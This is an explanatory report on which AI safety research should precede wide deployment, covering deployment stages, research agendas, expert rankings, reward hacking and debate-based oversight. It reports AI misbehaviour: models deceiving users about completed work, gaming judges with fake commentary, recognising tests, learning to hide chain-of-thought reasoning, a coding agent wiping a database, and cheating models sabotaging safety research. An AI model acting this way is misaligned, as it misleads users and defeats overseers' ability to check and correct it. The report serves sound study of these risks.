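# Which AI safety research should come before wide deployment, and how its progress is judged

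## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI safety research is the technical study of how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend, and how to find out whether they do. Some of this research is foundational, meaning that other safety claims depend on its results. Suppose a company tests its chatbot and then describes it as safe for teenagers. However carefully the company ran its tests, its claim is only as good as the research that connects the chatbot's behaviour in such tests with its behaviour when teenagers use it at home.

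Many people think foundational research must advance before wide deployment. Wide deployment here means that so many people and institutions use AI systems, or the systems act with so much autonomy, that they would be hard to withdraw.

A workable reading of "before" is that each step of deployment should wait for the research results it relies on. A developer might let people chat with a model once certain questions have been answered, but let it spend their money only once some harder questions have been answered too. On a strict reading, developers would have to wait until the research is complete. Research fields are never complete, so that would amount to a permanent ban, which is a different proposal and needs its own argument.

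The order of research matters because faults become harder to fix after wide deployment. A developer who finds a fault in the laboratory can correct it with some retraining. Correcting the same fault is far harder once hospitals have reorganised their records around the system, and some releases cannot be undone at all. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, notes that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download, after releasing it. But the review also describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who risk ineffective or even harmful measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

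### How developers make a frontier model

Much of the difficulty comes from how developers build these systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. It is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and engineers don't set them by hand.

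In the first main stage, pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, pictures and sound. With text, the network usually has to predict what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This continues for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but has not yet been trained to be useful.

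Post-training supplies that, largely through reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Sometimes the score reflects which answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code runs correctly. Developers now also train many models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. A person or another program can read these steps.

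A programmer who wants a cash machine never to pay out more than the account holds writes an instruction for that, which another programmer can find and check. A frontier model contains no such instruction for honesty or any other behavior. Its developers choose the training examples and the scoring rule, then test the model to learn how it behaves. The scoring rule is only a proxy for what they want. If a coding model is rewarded whenever the tests pass, it gets the same reward for tampering with the tests as for repairing the program. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on the training or test measure without doing the intended task.

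The model is only one part of what people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and access to the web. An agent is a system that plans and acts over many steps, using tools, with little human oversight. To make one, developers add software that gives the model a goal and carries out each action the model proposes, such as opening a web page. The software then returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action.

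*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) identifies the ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative systems. If a chatbot misstates an airline's refund rule, the user may still check the rule before acting, but an agent that makes the same mistake may cancel the ticket before the user can check.

### Specification, validation, verification and assurance

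Engineers have a vocabulary for asking whether a system deserves trust. Casper and Mindermann adapt it to AI in their glossary, though they warn that other authors define the same words differently. This report relies on four of these words, and a household example from *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's December 2026 announcement about its personal agents, is enough to explain them. A customer bought a television a few weeks ago. The agent, which OpenAI calls a dot, finds that the television now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the customer approves.

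The specification defines what the system should do. For this errand, it might be that if the store now sells the same television for less and its policy covers the difference, the system should tell the customer, and file a request only after the customer agrees.

Validation means checking whether what the specification describes is what people need. For example, the store might handle price matches by cancelling the old sale and entering a new one, which also cancels the customer's extended warranty. The agent would then follow the specification exactly, and the customer would get $300 back but lose the warranty. More testing of the agent against the specification would never reveal this fault, because the fault is in the specification.

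Verification means checking whether the system meets its specification. Here, the agent must wait for approval every time, even when the store's web page contains a sentence that resembles an approval or the customer replies "maybe". The developer can run thousands of trial refunds and count the failures. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that users of dots confirm every payment. A developer can make verification easier by putting this kind of confirmation in the ordinary software around the model, where a programmer can inspect it as they would inspect the cash machine.

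The agent may still describe the request falsely when it seeks approval, in which case the customer's approval means little. This worry has some basis, since OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 in part because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

Assurance is the process of determining whether the system performs as intended. It includes specification, validation and verification, as well as the design and building in between. If any of these fails, the system lacks assurance. The refund agent could pass every trial and still lack assurance because of the warranty.

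### Four steps of deployment

This report treats deployment as four steps, rather than as a single event on the day a product goes on sale. The steps differ in who bears the risk and in how hard they are to reverse.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for real work, whether or not the public ever gets it. The developer can stop at any time, but outsiders know little about such use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among its main evidence gaps. Public release usually comes next, followed by use with wide autonomy, where agents act on people's accounts and money. The last stage is dependence by institutions, when a firm or public office has arranged its work around the system and could not easily go back. The order can vary, since a developer can give an unreleased model a great deal of autonomy inside the company. Casper and Mindermann report that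 frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, so that the human operators may struggle to understand the oversight itself.

The question of what should come before public release is largely out of date, because AI is already widely used. OpenAI said in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying ones. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) puts the weekly number at 100 million in November 2023, so it has grown twelvefold in about three years. Google's Gemini app has a billion monthly users, and Meta's assistant had more than a billion in autumn 2025, though monthly and weekly counts are not comparable, as TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out. Companies also have an interest in reporting large numbers, and one person may be counted in several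 of them. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026, with 31.3% in the United States and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft sells AI too, but its figure at least measures people rather than accounts.

AI systems that act on their own are now reaching many users. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots for subscribers on expensive plans. Each dot runs without prompting on its own cloud computer and, with permission, can sign in to websites using its owner's stored passwords. *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that a dot can connect to more than 10,000 services and that its owner can follow and stop its tasks on a screen. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in December the company extended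 dots from the $100-a-month plan to the $20 one, and to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Dots are switched on by default for business customers on the Enterprise plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has told reporters to expect a version for billions of people someday.

It is harder to say how many people have handed such tasks to an agent, but a Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners gives one indication. Among those who use AI, 86% rely on standalone chatbots and only 18% use agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), an article mainly about rural owners.

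Institutional dependence is the hardest step to measure, because surveys mostly measure use. Even the figures for use vary widely depending on who is asked. The US Census Bureau asks a large rotating panel of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, used its data to calculate averages up to early October 2026 of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees and between 21% and 28% for those with fewer than 100. (The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so these numbers cannot extend the older series.) The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, puts use among small businesses at 66%. Goldman Sachs found 86%, but it surveyed 2,473 alumni of its own training programme, who are presumably keener than most. The Census figures deserve the most weight for American firms in general.

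Surveys that measure how deeply firms use AI have found little deep use so far. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that only 15% of the businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey have fully integrated AI into their core operations, and that about three quarters of those using AI have no formal policy on how employees may use it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms use AI, but the executives average only an hour and a half of use a week, and nine in ten report no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. A firm that has seen no effect from a tool could probably stop using it without much disruption.

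However, Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) relays the Chamber's finding that 78% of small businesses using AI believe limited access would slow their growth, and 75% believe it would hurt their profits. These are answers to a hypothetical question, published by an organisation that lobbies on AI laws. They show that businesses expect limited access to harm them, not that they would be unable to manage. The growth in AI use is clearer than its current level. Among the largest American firms, use rose from about 30% to about 40% between February and October 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that individual users also use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time.

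The question is still open for wide autonomy and institutional dependence, which are at an early stage. Each more capable model also reopens it, even for steps that earlier models have passed. The dots show how quickly this happens. OpenAI launched them on GPT-6 Astra, the day after announcing that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. In November it began sending some of their tasks to cheaper models, and by the middle of that month it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Although the product kept its name throughout, anything verified about the refund agent in September needed checking again before Christmas.

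### The two halves of the question

The question is which results a given step of deployment needs and how anyone would know that researchers had reached them. The second part is easy to neglect, but without an answer to it, a developer can call the research sufficient whenever a product is ready, and a critic can keep calling it insufficient indefinitely.

Alignment means making a system's behaviour and goals match what its developers and users intend. If the refund agent were aligned, for example, it would actually seek approval, not merely produce messages that score well. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work that people cannot readily check themselves, such as a forty-page tax return. The most troubling failure would be scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. Its good behaviour under observation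 would then be poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. It might partly make up for the lack of a line of code that explains that behaviour. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's actions and reasoning, including its written chain of thought. Robustness means holding to intended behaviour under attack or in conditions unlike those of training. An agent lacks robustness if it files a refund because a web page contains a forged approval.

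To judge whether any of this has succeeded, developers rely mostly on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation's usefulness depends on its validity, the extent to which it measures what it claims to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. It also finds that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and it threatens validity because the model may behave well only during the test.

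Test results must also lead to decisions. A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, that triggers required safeguards or a halt. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Because the argument applies only to that use, a safety case for an agent that drafts refund requests does not cover an agent that files them.

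## Which research areas are called foundational

People who say that some AI safety research must come first usually have a published list of open problems in mind. Researchers have been writing such lists for about ten years. The lists differ in scope and in how researchers compiled them, and few include a criterion for what makes one problem more basic than another.

### Lists from 2016 to 2025

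*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential early list by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, describes five problems using an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, a side effect nobody thought to forbid. It might cover its camera, see no mess and earn full reward, which is reward hacking. Its owners cannot check every item it throws away, so they need some form of scalable oversight. While learning to mop, it might try a wet mop on an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor, a failure of robustness.

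*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) widened the scope. It grouped machine learning (ML) safety problems under four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Monitoring covered detecting odd behavior or unexpected new abilities in a model. Systemic safety dealt with the model's surroundings, for example by using ML to strengthen computer security.

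*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), by Anwar and colleagues, identifies 18 foundational challenges and breaks them down into more than 200 research questions. Some concern gaps in the scientific understanding of language models, others the methods for developing and deploying them, and the rest their effects on society. In all three of these works, the authors used their own judgement to decide what to include.

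Some companies have also published their own research plans, including Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues. AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. The plan sorts risks into four kinds: misuse, in which a person uses the system to cause harm; misalignment, in which the system knowingly acts against its developers' wishes; mistakes, in which the system causes harm unknowingly; and harm from the interaction of many people and systems, with nobody clearly at fault. It concentrates on the first two. To guard against misalignment, it proposes that the developer try to train an aligned model, then restrict and monitor the model as if the training had failed. Interpretability supports both measures. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025)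 found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI, only the personal views of one of its researchers.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is the broadest attempt at a common list. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025, and Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) published the result in May. A planning committee drafted a synthesis of existing agendas, and the participants commented on it over several rounds. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority described the Consensus as a living document, and a second edition followed 14 months later.

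These lists are not fully independent. Tegmark and colleagues name 13 agendas they drew on besides the International AI Safety Report, including the 2021 and 2024 lists and Google DeepMind's plan. A problem may appear on every list partly because later authors read the earlier ones.

### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

The second edition came out in July 2026, after a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean government institutes for AI safety or security also took part, as did academics and civil society groups. All of them contributed as individuals, so the document does not commit their employers to anything. Casper and Mindermann, two of its three lead writers, acknowledge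 that contributors disagreed about how to prioritise the research, so the consensus is mainly about which research belongs on the list.

The document arranges research under four pillars. The refund agent can illustrate them:

- Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. A tester who counts false refund requests before launch is doing this.
- Development covers specification, validation, design and verification. Training the agent to wait for approval belongs here.
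- Control means monitoring a running system and intervening. The developer might halt any agent that files twenty refunds in a minute.
- Societal resilience prepares society for failures that get past the other three. Stores might, for instance, share reports of agents that file fraudulent claims.

Evaluation falls mostly under risk assessment. Interpretability, as a means of verification, and most work on robustness fall under development. Scalable oversight falls under control. Alignment has no heading of its own. Casper and Mindermann explain that current alignment research in practice deals only with behaviour, because scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's models have.

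In 2025, resilience was the last part of the chapter on control. The authors made it a pillar in 2026 because incidents of misuse and malfunction had multiplied, which they took as a sign that prevention alone was not enough. They cite an estimate that realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. Such a large increase implies a low starting point, but it also means existing safeguards did not stop the spread. The new pillar took over monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem from control and added identification systems and institutions for AI agents.

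The 2026 edition singles out three priorities, one of which is addressing AI that resists oversight. Models can recognise tests and now also find loopholes in them. Nobody has verified that the AI systems developers use as supervisors are themselves aligned. Casper and Mindermann call for tests that models cannot tell apart from real use, chains of thought that stay honest and readable, and ways to verify AI supervisors. They also want measures of how far developers have automated their own research. They do not think current systems are capable enough to escape human control altogether, but they see growing evidence of the separate abilities that escape would require.

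Open-weight models are another priority. By common benchmarks they trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months, so a safeguard that works only on closed models may help for less than a year. Anyone who downloads the weights can switch off the content filters and retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The safeguard that is currently hardest to remove is keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and Mindermann cite an experiment in which researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's pretraining data. The model resisted later attempts to teach it that material more than ten times better than models protected only after pretraining. Methods that try to make a trained model "unlearn" such knowledge have done worse, and the best withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Before releasing an open-weight model, developers still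 rarely test what it could do if someone retrained it for harm.

The remaining priority is misuse, above all for cyberattacks, biological weapons and sexual images made without consent. Several developers say their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. The document's research proposals include faster ways to repair software, screening of commercial DNA orders, and "uplift studies", which compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without an AI system. However, Casper and Mindermann consider the science on child safety and abusive images comparatively mature, and say the main obstacle is getting companies to standardise and adopt it.

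### How specialists rank the areas

The Singapore documents set out priorities without scoring them. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to score research areas. It took its initial categories largely from the 2024 list by Anwar and colleagues and ended up with 105 areas. Of the 515 researchers invited, many of whom had written important papers on those areas, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025, each rating only areas they knew.

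Respondents rated each area's importance and tractability from 1 to 5. The importance rating measured how strongly they agreed that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability rating measured how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gives a "promise" score of up to 25.

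| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
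| Evaluating cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Six of the ten highest-ranked areas concern better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The exact order means little, because the top area would have dropped to third place if one of the three people who rated its importance had given it a 4 instead of a 5. O'Brien and colleagues treat the results as a rough indication. People also rated the areas they worked in, so the scores partly reflect differences in how enthusiastic groups of researchers are about their own subject, which a larger sample would not fix.

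The survey's most useful finding may be that eight areas missed the top of the ranking even though respondents considered them highly important. Respondents doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much in these areas. Some involve security engineering, such as protecting model weights from theft. The others involve a deep understanding of models, including how they reason internally and how to extract the knowledge they contain. Much of interpretability therefore ranks low because it is expensive and slow. A funder with a bigger budget and ten years could reasonably reverse the order.

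A second ranking, limited to security, gave similar results. *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) presents work by the AI security company Irregular, the research institute RAND and others, with advice from more than 20 experts. The most cost-effective priorities were shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices. The most important ones tended to need governments and large institutions, or deep technical research. One example is confidential computing, in which a model runs inside protected hardware so that even the owner of the computer cannot inspect it. Respondents to the 2025 survey also listed confidential computing among the important areas that a small grant could not solve.

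### Why a problem counts as foundational

Neither ranking scored how foundational a problem is. Irregular uses the word for the cheap shared tools that the field lacks, which is nearly the opposite of the deep research others mean by it. Three reasons for calling a problem foundational recur in this literature: other assurances may depend on solving it, failures may be impossible to undo after release, or commercial incentives may not produce a solution. A problem can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, so alignment, interpretability, robustness and evaluation are worth checking against each.

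Evaluation has the strongest case for being called foundational, because other safety claims depend on it. Developers who say that a model is aligned, resists attack or lacks some dangerous ability nearly always cite test results. Alignment comes close, because an AI supervisor provides no assurance if it is itself misaligned. Robustness matters to every claim about a system that strangers can tamper with. Interpretability has the weakest case at present. Some developers use it to supplement their alignment tests and to monitor running models, but Casper and Mindermann find it unclear how much it adds to simpler methods. It would become more important if researchers could no longer trust behavioural tests, which is a serious possibility because models can recognise when they are being tested.

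Ranking the areas by how hard their failures are to reverse gives a different order. Robustness in open-weight models is the clearest case, because a developer who discovers that a safeguard is easy to remove cannot retrieve the copies. A developer can withdraw a misaligned closed model, at least while the model is unable to resist and before institutions depend on it. In evaluation, a test that misses a dangerous ability does permanent damage only if someone then releases the weights or the model acts on that ability. A mistaken interpretability result can mislead developers in the same way, but few release decisions have relied on such results so far.

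Developers have a strong incentive to make products that follow instructions. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on improving models' behaviour by adjusting their outputs in training, and that most of the industry funds this work. It estimates that 10 to 50 work on unlearning. These are rough guesses by reviewers who spent about two hours on each topic, and the categories differ in breadth, but the gap is large. The same review estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large developers.

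The pursuit of sales can even work against alignment. A chatbot trained to win users' approval may learn to flatter them, including when they describe harmful plans. Robustness is a partial exception to the pattern. Fear that fraudsters will hijack agents is holding back customers, so developers can make money by reducing that fear. They have less to gain from making an open-weight model hard to misuse after release. The incentive for evaluation also depends on the result. A high score on a programming test helps to sell a model, but a finding that it can assist with a biological attack may delay its release.

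Alignment and evaluation therefore have the strongest claim to be foundational. Robustness has an equally strong claim when a release cannot be reversed. The case for interpretability is based more on what it might provide later than on how much other safety assurances rely on it now.

### How the areas depend on one another

Suppose the developer claims that the refund agent never lies when it asks a customer for approval, and cites 10,000 trial refunds without a lie. This is a claim about alignment, but it depends on evaluation, because it assumes that the agent behaves in customers' homes as it did in the trials. If the agent can recognise a trial, the result is much less informative. Casper and Mindermann report that the testing organisation Apollo Research found so many signs that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests that it decided its own evaluations could not give reliable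 evidence of the model's alignment.

The developer might turn to interpretability to look for internal signs of dishonesty. Researchers then have to show that these signs really indicate dishonesty, usually by testing the method on models they already know to be honest or dishonest, perhaps because they trained the models to lie. That test is another evaluation, and its result may not carry over to an agent that learned to lie on its own.

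Robustness matters because customers' agents will encounter web pages that no tester wrote. Testers can try forged approvals, but an agent could behave worse than anything they observe. A monitor designed to detect lies is also vulnerable, since an attacker may learn to fool it.

Progress in one area can also damage another. For example, a developer might penalise an agent during training whenever the monitor detects a plan to lie in its chain of thought. The alarms would become rarer, but Casper and Mindermann warn that such training can teach a model to hide its reasoning. The developer could then have an agent that looks better aligned but is harder to check.

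So nobody can finish one of these areas and then move on to the next. A developer deciding whether to let the agent file refunds needs enough progress in each to support that decision, and even great progress in one may not make up for a gap in another.

### How much progress would be enough

The lists do little to define how much progress is enough. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that an area's core challenges had been resolved. They did not define what would count as resolving them, but invited respondents to suggest indicators of progress. The Singapore documents describe risk assessment as a way to find out whether a system has crossed a threshold that requires action. But Casper and Mindermann list developing practical thresholds as research still to be done, and say that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. They say that jet engines and nuclear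 reactors have quantitative safety standards, but that current methods cannot give strong quantitative assurances of safety for frontier models.

Such lists are also biased toward well-defined problems. Arb Research admits that its review mostly captures problems that someone can already write a paper about. Problems that nobody yet knows how to state clearly may be more fundamental, but they are harder to list and even harder to rank.

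Better research would not have prevented some of the harm so far. Casper and Mindermann write in their summary that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods, though in their chapter on development they say more cautiously that some likely were. They mean ordinary methods such as further training, monitoring, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. For some prominent incidents, researchers had predicted the problem and known for years how to reduce it, but market incentives did not lead companies to act.

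The document does not say which incidents these were, but elsewhere it describes one from July 2025 in which an AI coding agent wiped a company's database. Engineers can limit such damage with a simple precaution called sandboxing, which confines a program to an environment where it cannot access anything important. Making deployment wait for new research would not help when a company fails to use a safeguard it already has. Casper and Mindermann therefore ask for stronger incentives and accountability, and they add to their research priorities the question of which company processes lead to missing or inadequate safeguards.

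## Alignment: getting a system to pursue what it was meant to

To align the refund agent, its developer has to solve three problems: specification, reward and generalisation. Reward means scoring the agent's work in training so that doing the errand properly gets a higher score than anything else it might try. Generalisation means making sure that what the agent learns still holds for stores, customers and kinds of errand that were not in its training.

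Google DeepMind's plan, by Shah and colleagues, is mostly about reward and generalisation. They propose that developers get better at overseeing a model's work, use that oversight to train the model, and work out which tasks they need to oversee for the model to behave well on the rest.

### Stating the intended behaviour

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. The Model Spec ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's rules outrank those of a business that builds on the model, and the business's rules outrank the user's, so a customer should not be able to talk a store's agent out of the store's policy. Anthropic's constitution, which the company rewrote in January 2026, has a short list of absolute prohibitions. For everything else, it mostly explains the values that Claude should weigh against one another.

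Both styles have a drawback. A tester can easily check a rule such as "never file a request without approval", but it doesn't protect the customer from losing a warranty. "Act in the customer's interest" does cover that loss, but two careful testers may disagree about whether the agent followed it.

Developers then have to train a model to follow such a document. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. Another model then scores new answers against the same principles, and those scores become the reward for further training. This last step is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

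When a model's reward conflicts with its written instructions, training tends to make it follow the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) told a model at Google DeepMind to act as an honest critic of mathematical solutions and to confirm the correct ones, but rewarded it for getting a judge to reject the solution. Late in training, it rarely confirmed any solution and behaved just like a critic instructed to attack.

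The reward also overrode a bad instruction. The researchers told the problem-solving model to give wrong answers, but rewarded it for answers the judge accepted. It learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. That is reassuring when the instruction is bad, but it means a good specification achieves little unless the reward favors the same behavior.

### How reward hacking arises

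Suppose the developer trains the refund agent using a reviewer, another model that approves or rejects the report the agent writes after each errand. If the agent does the work and reports the result honestly, it gets the refund 70% of the time, and the reviewer approves the successes and rejects the failures. If the agent skips most of the work and confidently reports that the money is on its way, the reviewer approves 90% of the reports, although only 20% of them lead to a refund.

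| Bluffs per 100 errands | Reports the reviewer approves | Refunds customers receive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 65 |
| 60 | 82 | 40 |
| 100 | 90 | 20 |

Bluffs win approval more often than honest work, so each round of training produces more of them. Approvals rise from 72 to 90 while customers' refunds fall from 65 to 20, so a developer who looks only at approvals sees an agent that is improving.

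In this example, honest work earns more reward as long as the reviewer approves fewer than 70% of bluffs. If the errand is so hard that honest work succeeds only 5% of the time, the reviewer has to reject more than 95% of bluffs to keep honest work the better strategy. If the errand is impossible, a single mistaken approval is enough to make bluffing the better strategy. Harder tasks therefore make reward hacking more attractive even if the reviewer is no worse. The developer can reduce this incentive by giving some credit for honestly reporting that the errand cannot be done.

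Kenton and colleagues recorded the same pattern in a real model. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model had learned to insert fake commentary from the judge into its answers, and did so in about 90% of them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

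The researchers could see the decline because they had the correct answers and had kept them out of training. A developer without those answers would have seen only the rising reward and not known when to stop. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that engineers can no longer treat such failures as separate bugs, partly because today's models can reason about how their work will be evaluated.

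### Supervising work that people cannot check

Scalable oversight aims to make reviewers harder to fool, even when they couldn't do the work alone. The best-studied method is debate, and the forty-page tax return shows how it works.

One AI system, Alice, prepares a customer's tax return and concludes that the customer is owed $4,180. The judge does not have time to redo the return. A second system, Bob, reads it and earns a reward if he convinces the judge that it is wrong. Bob writes that the home-office cost on page 9 appears again on page 31. The judge then only has to compare those two pages. In Kenton and colleagues' scheme, the judge votes eight times, so if Bob gets six votes, his reward is 0.75 and Alice's is 0.25.

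Over thousands of returns, Alice should learn to leave no errors for Bob to find. Bob can still invent an error in a correct return. In some versions of debate, Alice may then reply, perhaps by pointing out that the two entries cover different rooms. Debate depends on false accusations being easier to refute than true ones. If Bob can make accusations faster than the judge can check them, he will learn to do that instead of looking for real errors.

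Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and supported it with a result from the mathematics of computation. A judge with little time can check some answers when given a proof. For example, someone can prove that a school timetable without clashes exists by producing one. Such problems belong to a class called NP. With two debaters and a number of turns that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, the same judge can in principle certify answers to problems in a class called PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes questions such as whether the first player can force a win in certain board games.

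*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions how useful this result is in practice. No computer, however intelligent, is likely to solve the hardest instances of NP problems, let alone PSPACE ones, so a guarantee about judging such solutions may never apply to a real system. The paper argues that a theory of oversight has to start from learning, because what a real model can do depends on what it was able to learn.

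The experimental evidence is more encouraging, within limits. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics training, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and held up as training continued. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The steadiness matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because most developers who need scalable oversight will have no answer key for detecting when accuracy has peaked.

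But the researchers had to restrain the critic, Bob, to get this result. In early trials without a word limit, he swayed the judge on almost every problem by writing at length. They limited his criticisms to at most 150 words, and they think current critics will learn to fool the judge unless restricted. A word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. With a weaker judge, Bob often bluffed and made up quotations. When the researchers instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly.

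People may judge debates differently from weaker AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about unfamiliar science and technology, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

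The judges chose between two statements, so guessing would score 50%. Debate took people from below that level to slightly above it. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, which helps to explain the low starting point. Combining several judges in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%, which is still too low to rely on for approving a tax return. The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

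In recursive reward modelling, AI evaluators do some of the judging, under a chain of supervision that ends with people. Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the result. They work best in mathematics and programming, where a single step is often plainly right or wrong. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, says it is too early to rank these methods for agents in real use, whose individual steps are often not clearly right or wrong.

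Developers do not seem to depend on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier developer using such a protocol in production. Companies do not publish everything they do, so some may use these methods privately, but outsiders cannot cite unpublished use as evidence that the methods work.

### Whether good behaviour carries over from training

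Even a perfect reward applies only to the situations that come up in training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training can also spread bad behaviour far beyond the task. They trained a model to insert security holes when users asked for ordinary code, without telling them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

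*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. One interpretation is that the model learns from the bad examples to write as a generally untrustworthy character, which then appears in other conversations.

Reward hacking can cause the same broad misbehavior as training on deliberately insecure code, and it is more worrying because it arises in ordinary training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

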